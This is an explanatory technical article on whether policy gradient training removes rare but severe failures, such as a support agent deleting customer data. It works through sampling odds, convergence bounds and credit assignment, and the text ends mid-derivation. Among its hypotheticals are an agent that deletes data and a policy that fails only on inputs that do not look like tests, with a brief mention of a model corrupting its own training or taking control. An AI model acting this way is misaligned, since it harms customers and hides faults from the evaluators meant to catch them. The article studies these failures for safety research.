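# Whether policy gradient training corrects rare severe failures

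## What the question is and the terms it needs

Policy gradient training is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores given to its behaviour. The methods run the model, score what it does, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less probable. Developers use them to turn language models into assistants and into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. It is much less clear whether the methods also remove failures that do great harm but almost never happen, because training relies on sampled runs, which seldom include such failures.

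An agent that handles support tasks for a software company might delete a customer's data once in a million tasks. If a task earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a deletion subtracts 1,000 points, then deletions lower the agent's true average from 0.800 to 0.799. A test of 10,000 tasks is too small to detect this difference, because chance alone moves its average by about 0.004. About 99 in 100 such tests also contain no deletions, so their averages are the same as they would be for an agent without the fault. If the penalty were a million points, the true average would be −0.2, but those 99 tests in 100 would still average about 0.8. The average is fair in that it weighs each outcome by how often it occurs, but most samples of ordinary size contain no deletions.

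The failure shows up when a model is used on a large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If the failure occurs in one task in a million, a billion tasks will produce about a thousand deletions.

### How a score becomes an update

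The policy is the model under training, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). An episode is one complete run of the policy on one input (one full answer, or one agent task from instruction to finish). A judge, which may be a person, another model or a program, gives rewards for what happened in the episode, and the return, R, is the sum of those rewards. In language-model training, the return usually includes a deduction for drifting from the starting model. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an episode contains the severe failure, and the severity, C, is the penalty the failure should receive, in units of reward. In the first version of the example, p is one in a million and C is 1,000.

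The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its adjustments point, on average, along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which the average score rises fastest. In today's notation the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

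where J is the average return, θ stands for the parameters, x is an input from the training set D, and y is everything the policy π did in response.

The symbol E denotes the average over all possible episodes. No one can compute that average directly, so a training run estimates it from a batch of episodes that the current policy has just produced. In this method, called on-policy training, the policy's own probabilities determine what the batch contains.

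The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled episode more probable. An episode's log-probability is the sum of its actions' log-probabilities, so the gradient is also a sum, with one term for each action.

The update multiplies that direction by the advantage, R − b, where the baseline b is the score the trainer expected. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, making the episode more likely, and a negative one moves them the opposite way, by an amount proportional to its size. With a baseline of 0.8, the advantage is 0.2 for a successful support task, −0.8 for an unsuccessful one, and about −1,000 for one that ends in a deletion.

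Subtracting the baseline b reduces noise without biasing the result, provided that b does not depend on the episode whose reward it is subtracted from. The probabilities of all possible episodes always sum to one, so any changes in them cancel out and the last factor averages exactly zero. Multiplying that factor by a constant b leaves the average at zero. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the running average of all rewards so far as a strong choice of baseline that needs no extra parameters.

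Severity enters this formula only through the return of an episode in which the failure occurred. If a batch contains no deletions, the update is the same whether the penalty for a deletion is ten points or ten million, except for a small effect through the baseline if an earlier batch contained one. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, illustrate this dependence on sampled episodes with a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward speed. In five sampled runs, it falls forwards, falls backwards, stands still, or takes a step or two but doesn't go on to walk. The update favours falling forwards, even though walking would have earned far more reward, because no run in the batch included walking.

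Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two later methods that dominate language-model work. It keeps the REINFORCE idea but clips the update, so that training stops pushing an action's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value when the policy produced the episode. PPO usually computes advantages using a critic, a second network that predicts the return from each point in the episode.

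Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, commonly dividing the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then applies a clipped update like PPO's.

In a close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), each answer's baseline is the average score of the *other* answers to that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as comparing each answer with its siblings. Suppose the support agent makes eight attempts at one task, seven score 1, and one deletes the data and scores −1,000. The deleting attempt has a baseline of 1 and an advantage of −1,001. Each of the other seven has a baseline of −142 and an advantage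 of 143, mostly because it is compared with the attempt that deleted the data. If all eight score 1, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

REINFORCE is a reasonable stand-in for policy gradient methods in general when the question is which behaviors an update can change. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and that a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. They trained language models on human preferences between single answers, so their results do not show how similar the methods are on long agent tasks.

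The judge normally scores only the finished answer, so Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action. The token-by-token version of RLOO gives every token the same advantage. Under this whole-episode credit, the command that deleted the data and the polite greeting before it both receive −1,000.

### Rare actions, rare inputs and behaviour under test

Two policies with the same overall failure rate of one in a million can differ in how their failures are spread across inputs. Policy A fails with probability one in a million on every input, while Policy B fails every time on one input in a million and never on the rest.

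| | Policy A (rare action) | Policy B (rare input) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate p | one in a million | one in a million |
| Chance of at least one failure in a million tasks | 63% | 63% |
| Highest failure probability on any single input | one in a million | 1 |
| Repeating a failed task 100 times | almost certainly no further failure | 100 further failures |

Running each task once and counting the failures cannot distinguish policy A from policy B. That requires running the same input many times, which measures what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, the probability that a given query produces the behaviour in question. The failure rate p is the average elicitation probability over all inputs. Policies A and B have the same average, but their elicitation probabilities are distributed differently across inputs.

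Real models seem to mix the two. Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability of a harmful answer to each. As with policy A, many queries had a probability below 1% but above zero, and a prompt that mostly drew refusals could still yield usable instructions after enough repetitions. They also found that much of the risk at deployment often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which is closer to policy B. All of these queries were attempts to cause harm, so the mix could differ for an agent doing ordinary support work.

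If the operator makes the agent always take its most probable action, policy A stops deleting data, at least where the deletion is a single improbable command, but policy B deletes it as often as before. Under group comparison, when training uses policy B's bad input, all eight attempts delete the data and get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the deletion goes uncorrected. A running-average baseline would have given each attempt a large negative advantage.

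Rare actions and rare inputs also require different searches for examples. When the action is rare, the trainer already has the input and needs to find a bad output to it. For a rare input, the trainer has to find the input itself, which is the purpose of red-teaming. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Their method looks for low-scoring outputs to a given prompt, whereas red-teaming looks for prompts that tend to produce such outputs.

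A policy's behaviour may also depend on whether its input looks like a test. Imagine a policy C that deletes data on one real task in a million, but never on a task that resembles training or evaluation. This could happen without anything like a plan if every training task used obviously invented customer names and the failure depended on real ones. Calling this a rare input would be misleading, because policy C's bad input never appears in training, whereas policy B's appears there as often as in use. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Policy C breaks that assumption for the inputs that cause the failure, so a longer test of the same kind would not reveal the failure.

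### Two opposed first answers

People who meet the problem for the first time tend to give one of two answers.

One view is that a severe penalty makes up for rarity. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the average return, and a failure with probability p and penalty C lowers that average by p times C. A deletion that happens once in a million tasks and loses a million points therefore lowers the average as much as a fault that loses one point on every task. On this view, training will correct the rare failure if the trainer sets C high enough.

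Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested something close to this on Atari games. They declared certain outcomes catastrophic (in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen) and gave one group of agents a very large penalty for each. In Pong the penalty exceeded the best total score an agent achieved, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. They reasoned that the rate of catastrophes should "ideally" fall quickly to zero, but it seemed to settle at a low level above zero. In Pong they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on other things. The agent had to cause a catastrophe every so often to relearn that it was bad. These were small networks that learned a game from scratch, and a large pretrained model may forget differently. Still, the penalty did not eliminate catastrophes,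 even though the agents encountered them often enough to learn from them.

The opposite answer is that policy gradient training never corrects a failure it never samples. An episode missing from the batch has no return or advantage, so its penalty has no effect, however large. Saunders and colleagues make a similar claim about agents that learn by trial and error without a model of their environment. They say such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, "or a similar action", and experienced the bad result. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues more broadly that any technique relying on ordinary random sampling should fail to give the guarantees that highly reliable systems need. It estimates that such techniques make up perhaps 99% of the reinforcement learning literature of its day. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural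 Networks* warns that training can leave the probability of harmful tail events without meaningful control. These last two papers claim only that training lacks guarantees, which is weaker than claiming that it never corrects unsampled failures.

Zhao and colleagues state the position more carefully. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if it samples that output, but it may also do so indirectly in two ways. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of good outputs lowers the probability of others, possibly including the bad one. Punishing an output that resembles the bad one may also lower the probability of the bad one.

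Much of the dispute comes from the two sides talking about different quantities. The penalty argument concerns the average over infinitely many episodes, while the sampling argument concerns the few thousand or few million that a training run actually draws. One can accept the formula and still doubt that any affordable run comes close to its average. Even an infinite run would not correct policy C, because p is zero on every training input and the penalty term is therefore zero, however large the penalty. The two sides' real disagreement is over the phrase "or a similar action", because it is unclear how far a penalty for one action affects others. An agent penalized for overwriting a file without asking may also become less likely to delete a customer's data, or it may have learned something only about files.

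## Estimating how often training samples the failure and how fast it is reduced

It is hard to predict how far a penalty for one action will spread to others, but easier to work out what training does if the penalty doesn't spread and only samples of the failure itself reduce its rate. In that case, the result depends on how many failures a training run samples and how much each one lowers the failure rate.

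### How many failures a run samples

If episodes are independent and the failure rate p stays constant, the chance that N episodes all miss the failure is

$$(1-p)^N \;\approx\; e^{-pN}$$

If a failure occurs once in ten million episodes, a training run of one million episodes has about a 90% chance of never sampling it. If the developer then deploys the model for a billion episodes, it will fail about 100 times.

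Training needs about 0.7/p episodes, or 7 million in this example, for an even chance of sampling the failure at least once, and about 3/p, or 30 million, for a 95% chance. Estimating the failure's average penalty per episode, Cp, takes many more, because the typical relative error after N episodes is 1/√(pN). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 sampled failures, or a billion episodes. The severity C doesn't affect the relative error, because a larger penalty raises the average and the noise by the same factor.

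Methods such as GRPO sample several answers to each prompt. At eight answers per prompt, a million episodes cover only 125,000 prompts. This does not affect how often training samples a rare action, because the policy could take that action in any episode, but it makes a rare input less likely to appear. If the policy always fails on one prompt in ten million, the chance that the run includes such a prompt falls from about 10% with one answer per prompt to just over 1% with eight. Further passes over the same prompts do not raise that chance.

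The policy gradient is correct on average across all possible training runs, but a developer usually carries out only one. Suppose a single sampled failure were enough to eliminate the behaviour. About one run in ten would then produce a model without the fault, and the other nine would produce models that fail 100 times per billion episodes. The average would still be about 90 failures per billion.

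### How the average update shrinks a small probability

The derivations use a simple model. In one situation, the policy either behaves safely, for a reward of 0, or fails, for a reward of −C. A single parameter, the logit z, sets the probability of failing, p, and affects nothing else in the policy. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of failing, p/(1 − p). The judge recognises every failure and raises no false alarms. The trainer uses the plain policy gradient with a constant step size η and no cap on the penalty or the update. The most obvious difference from a language model is that each of a language model's parameters affects many actions.

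The average return in this model is −Cp, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If the trainer could compute the exact average gradient, each step would therefore move the logit by −ηCp(1 − p):

$$z_{t+1} \;=\; z_t-\eta\,C\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

For small p, this lowers p itself by about ηCp² per step. One factor of p is there because failures make up only a fraction p of the average. The other comes from the logit: when p is close to zero, a given change in z lowers p by a given percentage, so the absolute change shrinks along with p. A quantity that falls in proportion to its own square has a reciprocal that grows at a constant rate, so

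$$\frac{1}{p_t}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{p_0}+\eta\,C\,t$$

With η = 0.1 and C = 1,000, for example, 1/p grows by 100 per step. If the failure rate starts at one in a million, 1/p has to grow from one million to two million for the rate to halve, which takes 10,000 steps. Each further halving takes twice as long as the last, so the next two take 20,000 and 40,000 steps. The curves in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with RePULSe, their training method, flatten in this way.

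Multiplying p by C gives the expected cost that remains:

$$C\,p_t\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{C\,p_0}+\eta\,t}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\eta\,t}$$

The limit does not depend on the severity. The table shows the failure rate over training under two penalties, both starting from one in a million, with η = 0.1.

| Steps with the exact average | Remaining cost per episode, C = 1,000 | Remaining cost per episode, C = 1,000,000 |
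|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

After a million steps, the failure rate is about one in 100 million under the smaller penalty and one in 100 billion under the larger one. In the average update, a more severe penalty therefore helps make up for rarity by starting the correction sooner and driving the failure rate lower. But it does not lower the expected harm that remains after long training, because each of the rarer failures does more harm.

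No training run can follow this curve closely when the failure is rare. Estimating the average cost to within 10% for a single step would take about 100 million episodes at the starting failure rate, and more as the rate falls.

### What sampled updates do

Suppose that an actual run uses one episode per update and a baseline of zero, so that only failures move the logit. Each failure moves it by −ηC(1 − p), which is almost exactly −ηC when p is small. Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, each sampled failure multiplies the odds of failing by about

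$$e^{-\eta C}$$

If ηC is 0.1, each sampled failure lowers the odds of failure by about 10%, so seven of them halve the failure rate. Each further halving also takes seven failures, but sampling them takes twice as long as it did for the previous halving, so progress slows as the average update predicts.

The two versions agree closely when ηC is small but diverge when it is large. For small ηC, the failure rate after N episodes is about 1/(1/p₀ + ηCN), which approaches 1/(ηCN) once the run has sampled many failures. The next table shows what is needed to reduce the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion.

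| ηC | Effect of one sampled failure on the odds | Sampled failures needed | Expected number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% lower | 691 | 100 billion |
| 0.1 | 10% lower | 70 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 63% lower | 7 | 640 million |
| 10 | divided by about 22,000 | 1 | 1 million |

In the last row, one uncapped update takes the failure rate from one in a million to about one in 22 billion. In all four rows, 1/p grows on average by about e^(ηC) − 1 per episode, which is close to ηC when ηC is small. When ηC is large, few runs follow this average. Most of the growth comes from rare runs that sampled one more failure than usual, while in a typical run the failure rate stays at one level for a long time and then drops sharply. The first failure takes 1/p₀ episodes on average to appear, whatever the step size.

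These figures suggest using as large a penalty as possible, but common training methods cap rewards, gradients or changes in probability, so whether such a large update takes full effect depends on the optimiser. A large penalty also makes the assumption about the judge more important, because a single false alarm can suppress a good action as strongly as a correct report would suppress a bad one. For example, if the policy has ten equally likely acceptable commands and the judge mistakes one use of a command for a deletion, an update with ηC = 10 makes that command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the other nine.

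### Published convergence rates

Researchers have studied a close relative of this model, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a random reward that depends only on that action. The policy usually has one logit per action, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that in its simplest case, with two actions, the expected changes in the two logits are equal and opposite. The log-odds therefore move twice as fast as in the one-logit model, and the remaining expected cost tends to 1/(2ηt) rather than 1/(ηt).

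*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the shortfall (the best available average reward minus the policy's own) shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. It also proves that the shortfall cannot shrink faster. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most 1, it is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best actions. The 1/t decline therefore applies to softmax policy gradients in general, for ordinary faults as well as severe ones. Training that starts from a low failure rate starts far along this curve, where progress is already slow.

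*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later proved the 1/t rate for sampled gradients with a constant step size. Most earlier proofs needed step sizes that shrank over time and gave slower rates. The paper showed that the noise in the updates shrinks on its own as the policy comes to favour one action. It also showed that no action's probability falls faster than in proportion to 1/t, so training never stops sampling any action, including the bad ones.

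Their proof requires a step no larger than

$$\eta \;=\; \frac{\Delta^2}{40\,K^{3/2}\,R_{\max}^3}$$

where K is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward or penalty in absolute size, and Δ is the smallest gap between any two actions. A severe penalty makes this condition very strict. Suppose the support agent has three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1,000 points. The largest permitted step is then about 5 × 10⁻¹², a billion times smaller than if the worst action cost 1 point. At that step size, ηC is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and halving a failure rate of one in a million would take more than 100 trillion episodes. The condition is sufficient for the proof and may be far stricter than training needs, but it means that the guarantee does not cover any run that a developer could afford.

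*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) loosens the condition, allowing steps of up to about Δ_min²/(Δ_max log n), where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps in expected reward between the best action and another, and n is the number of rounds. Because Δ_max is the worst action's gap, a more severe failure still calls for smaller steps. The paper bounds regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. This bound grows in proportion to log(n)/η, where η is the step size, so smaller steps make it larger.

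Very bad actions can harm the choice between acceptable ones. In a companion paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) gives an example with two good actions of almost equal value and many much worse ones, using a continuous-time process to approximate the sampled updates. As training makes the bad actions less likely, both good ones become more likely. Unless the step size is about Δ² or smaller, where Δ is the small gap in value between the two good actions, noise determines which of them ends up with nearly all the probability. If it is the slightly worse one, the policy can keep it for a very long time. The example starts from a policy that takes the bad actions often, so it fits early training better than the correction of a failure that is already rare.

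With only two actions, the picture is much clearer. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, proved that the main part of the regret after T rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log(1+4\,\eta\,\Delta\,T)}{2\,\eta}$$

In this bound, the gap Δ, which corresponds to severity, appears only inside the logarithm. For large T the bound grows by about 1/(2ηT) per round, which matches the remaining expected loss from the simple derivation when each action has its own logit. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, equal starting probabilities and a step size smaller than roughly Δ.

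Above that threshold, the regret can grow as a power of T. In the problem that Baudry and colleagues use to prove this, the better action gives a reward of either +1 or −1, and the other always gives 0. With a large step, a streak of −1 rewards can make the better action so improbable that the policy never tries it again. Their simulations split into successful runs, which improve at the 1/t rate, and failed runs, in which the better action stays neglected to the end.

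Dividing all of the support agent's rewards by C makes the gap about 1, so the threshold requires ηC to be somewhat less than 1. The agent has an advantage over the policy in the theorem because it starts out almost certain to take the safe action. In the proof, the part of the bound that covers neglect of the better action is proportional to the starting odds of the worse one. Those odds are 1 for an even start and one in a million for the agent, so the danger from large steps is correspondingly small in a two-action problem. This conclusion no longer holds when there are several acceptable actions.

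*Small steps no more* removes the limit on step size. It proves that sampled policy gradient with any constant step size eventually brings the probability of the best action close to 1, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. In its simulations, this sometimes took more than a million updates when the step was large. The simulations used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million updates at each of four step sizes. At steps of 1 and 10, every run reached a shortfall of about one in a million or less. At a step of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck on a worse action at the end. At a step of 1,000, three were, although the shortfall in other runs got as small as e⁻²⁰⁰. These results fit the calculation for large ηC, in which a large step can suppress a bad action almost completely, but they also show that a large step can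 suppress the best action.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar division in continuous time. Any constant step size eventually leads to the best action, but the paper's logarithmic bound on regret holds only if the step size does not exceed a limit that shrinks as the number of actions grows.

| Result | Type of update | Step size | What it proves |
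|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues (2020) | Exact average | Constant | Shortfall of order 1/t, and no faster |
| Mei and colleagues (2023) | Sampled | Up to Δ²/(40K^1.5 R_max³) | Shortfall of order 1/t |
| *Small steps no more* | Sampled | Any constant | Best action wins eventually; average shortfall then falls as log(T)/T |
| Baudry and colleagues | Sampled, two actions | Below roughly Δ | Regret of order log(T)/η |
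| Lattimore, Lyapunov analysis | Sampled | Up to order Δ_min²/(Δ_max log n) | Regret of order K log(K) log(n)/η |
| *Convergence and Regret* | Continuous time | Up to order 1/K | Regret of order log(T) |

All these results concern a single situation with a separate logit for each action, so they describe a rare action better than a rare input. On a rare input that almost always leads to failure, the safe action is improbable, and softmax methods are slow in that case. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that convergence becomes unreasonably slow when the best action's probability is close to zero. Mei, Xiao and colleagues illustrated this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the first two had starting probabilities of 5% and 1%, training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When those two probabilities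 were swapped, training first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it, even with exact gradients.

The same one-logit derivation can be applied to a single bad input that makes up a fraction q of training episodes and on which the policy initially behaves safely with a small probability s. With small steps, training needs about 1/(ηCqs) episodes before safe behaviour becomes common on that input. If q is one in a million, s is 1% and ηC is 0.1, that is about a billion episodes, compared with 10 million to first halve the probability of an equally rare action. Once safe behaviour is common, the overall failure rate follows the same 1/(ηCN) curve as before.

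If q is zero, as it is for policy C, training does not change the failure. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give a formal example in which each situation has its own parameters and training omits one situation.

The guarantees weaken further when early decisions affect later ones. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed multi-step problems in which the number of updates needed to converge grows faster than exponentially with the effective length of an episode, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. This is a worst case, and ordinary agent tasks need not resemble it, but it shows that the 1/t rate for single decisions is not guaranteed in general for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

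Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of steps rather than as 1/t. However, the exponent is proportional to the smallest probability of any action, so if an action has a probability of one in a million, the guaranteed reduction per step is at most about a millionth of the remaining error. The policy also converges to one in which every action keeps some probability. In the two-action model, the odds of failing settle at e^(−C/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. These odds are negligible if C is much larger than τ, but substantial if the two are of similar size.

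### Continuing to train during deployment

A developer can also keep training the model on its real decisions after release. Every failure in use then becomes a training sample, and the model trains on the inputs that matter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this would be enough in what he calls low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. In such a setting, the model may do badly for a while if the inputs change, but further training adapts it before the losses add up.

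In the formal version, the model makes T decisions. The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference in value that the choice at any one decision can make, assuming that all later decisions are good ones. The delay, k, is the number of decisions that pass before what happened at one of them can influence the model through training. The goal is to keep the regret, measured against an aligned model (one that acts as its developers intend), within

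$$O\!\left(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}\right)$$

where O means "at most a constant multiple of". The regret per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which approaches zero as the decisions accumulate.

Christiano derives this bound by first assuming that the trainer can compute the true value of each decision. Online reinforcement learning can then follow a gradient that is correct on average. If the loss is also convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), a standard theorem shows that the total loss over T decisions exceeds that of the best fixed choice by an amount of order √T. Because the stakes are low, the harm from the model's mistakes while it is still learning is tolerable.

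The argument also requires that the model cannot corrupt its own training or take control from people before they can retrain it. It assumes some random exploration, so that the value of actions the model rarely takes is well defined.

Christiano concedes that the theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. He expects a similar bound to hold if training can easily find the aligned model, and he thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but he offers no proof. He accepts that nobody can compute the true value of a decision, which may depend on facts that only emerge years later. The realistic target is for the trained model to do as well as an aligned model according to the best judgement available at the time.

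For rare severe failures, the weak point is ρ. If one deletion costs C, then ρ is at least C. A policy that never corrects the failure loses pC per decision, and the bound becomes tighter than that only when Ck/√T is less than pC, ignoring constants. This requires

$$T \;>\; \left(\frac{k}{p}\right)^{2}$$

The severity cancels out here too. For a failure rate of one in a million and a delay of one decision, T has to exceed 10¹² before the bound rules out a model that never improves. By then, an uncorrected agent would have deleted the data of a million customers. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, T has to exceed 10¹⁸.

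Training may well correct the failure much sooner than this worst-case bound guarantees. In the one-logit model with small steps, the expected number of failures over N episodes is only about

$$\frac{\log(1+\eta\,C\,p_0N)}{\eta\,C}$$

With ηC = 0.1 and a starting rate of one in a million, a billion episodes would produce about 46 deletions, compared with 1,000 if the rate stayed the same. Larger steps would reduce the number further, but in this model the correction never begins before the first deletion. The first deletion is acceptable if it happens in a simulated environment or if the operator can restore the data from a backup. In both cases the true stakes of the decision are low, even if the trainer assigns it a large penalty. If the first failure is intolerable, retraining afterwards is too late, and Christiano treats such cases as a separate problem of robustness, outside the low-stakes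 setting.

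## Finding which action is blamed when a whole episode gets one score

In the one-logit model, each episode contains a single decision, so a failure can have only one cause. A support agent may take a thousand actions before the judge scores its work, and one penalty for the whole episode does not identify the action that deleted the data. The correction is noisy both because the number of failures varies by chance between batches and because the penalty for each failing episode also applies to hundreds of harmless actions.

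### When a larger penalty improves the signal

The signal-to-noise ratio of a sampled average is its true value divided by the typical chance error. When only failures carry a penalty, this ratio is √(Np), the inverse of the relative error worked out earlier, so it doesn't depend on severity either. If p is one in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a ratio of 0.1, whether the penalty for a deletion is ten points or ten million. Raising the ratio to 1 takes 100,000 episodes.

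Ordinary rewards add noise of their own. The support agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, so its ordinary reward has a standard deviation σ of 0.4 points. With that noise included, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{Np}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(pC^2)}}$$

Greater severity now raises the ratio, but only up to a limit. When C is well below σ/√p, most of the noise comes from ordinary rewards, and doubling C doubles the ratio. When C is well above σ/√p, nearly all the noise comes from the failures, and the ratio levels off at √(Np). For the support agent, with p at one in 100,000, σ/√p is about 126 points.

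| Penalty C | Signal-to-noise ratio after a million episodes | Episodes needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 0.25 | 16 million |
| 100 | 2.0 | 260,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 102,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 100,000 |

These figures describe the average return. They apply to the policy update only if ordinary episodes move the parameters that control the failure as much, per point of reward, as failing episodes do. In the one-logit model, ordinary episodes have little effect, because each moves the logit by only p times its advantage. A language model's actions share parameters, so the effect is probably larger there, but the formula doesn't give its size. The smaller this effect is, the smaller the penalty at which the ratio levels off, but the limit is still √(Np).

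### The curse of rarity

Engineers who train self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because almost all driving is uneventful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, compared two ways of estimating a gradient from n samples. Let X be the gradient from one sample and B the set of safety-critical events, which make up a share ρ of all samples. The first estimator averages every sample, and the second replaces every sample outside B with zero:

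$$\hat\mu_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i\,\mathbb{1}_B$$

If the gradients outside B average zero, both estimators are correct on average, and the second never has the larger variance. With one further assumption, Liu and Feng prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_1)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_2)$$

When one sample in a million is critical, the usual estimator therefore has at least a million times the variance of the other. The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), writes this factor as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀ ρ is the rarity, and describes the growth as exponential in r. This is the same factor of 1/ρ.

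Liu and Feng also assume that squared gradients are, on average, as large in critical events as in all events. They argue that this holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's random initial parameters largely determine the gradient. They add that the assumption simplifies the theory and is "not strictly required in practice".

A severe penalty breaks the assumption, because an episode's gradient is proportional to its advantage. If a deletion costs 1,000 points and ordinary rewards vary by 0.4, the squared gradient of a failing episode is about six million times that of an ordinary one, other things being equal. Writing K for that multiple, the ratio of the two variances becomes approximately

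$$1+\frac{1}{\rho K}$$

With K = 1, this is essentially the factor in the theorem. If one episode in 100,000 is critical, the ratio is about 16,000 for a penalty of 1 point, 2.6 for 100 points and 1.016 for 1,000 points. With the 1,000-point penalty, discarding every ordinary episode reduces the variance by less than 2%. The remaining noise comes from the small and variable number of failures, and the trainer can reduce it only by collecting more failures.

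The variance of the usual estimator does not have to grow as events become rarer, although the published version also states that it must, on the grounds that rarity should not much affect the variance of the critical-only estimator. If the gradients inside B keep their size, the variance of the critical-only estimator falls in proportion to ρ, because fewer of its terms differ from zero, and this cancels the factor of 1/ρ. Rarity does make the noise larger relative to the true gradient, which shrinks along with ρ. The 2022 version also makes this point about the signal-to-noise ratio.

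The condition that ordinary samples average zero is reasonable for an agent that has already mastered its everyday work. But an agent that is still learning to answer support requests gets useful gradients from ordinary episodes, and an estimator restricted to deletions would discard them.

In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may be a poor choice for B. They would include near misses, where the car gets into danger but doesn't crash, because the gradient needs rewards for the right manoeuvre as well as penalties for the wrong one. They would also leave out the uneventful early part of a crash recording. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on crashes and near misses together improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%, and that near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. The university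 is describing its own research and does not explain how the researchers measured the 90%. If near misses required the same correction as crashes, a thousand times as many events would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 32.

In a near miss, an agent might enter the command to delete a customer's data and then cancel at the confirmation prompt. A judge that looks only at the final result gives this episode 1 point. Training then reinforces both the delete command and the cancellation, so near misses are useful only if the scoring distinguishes between actions within an episode.

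### One culprit among a thousand actions

When only one of the T actions in an episode caused its failure, whole-episode credit still multiplies the sum of all T actions' gradients by about −C, so the update pushes down the probability of every action.

Suppose that the T gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, as unrelated directions in a space with very many dimensions roughly are. Their sum is then √T times as long as any one of them, and the cosine of the angle between the update and the culprit's own direction is

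$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}$$

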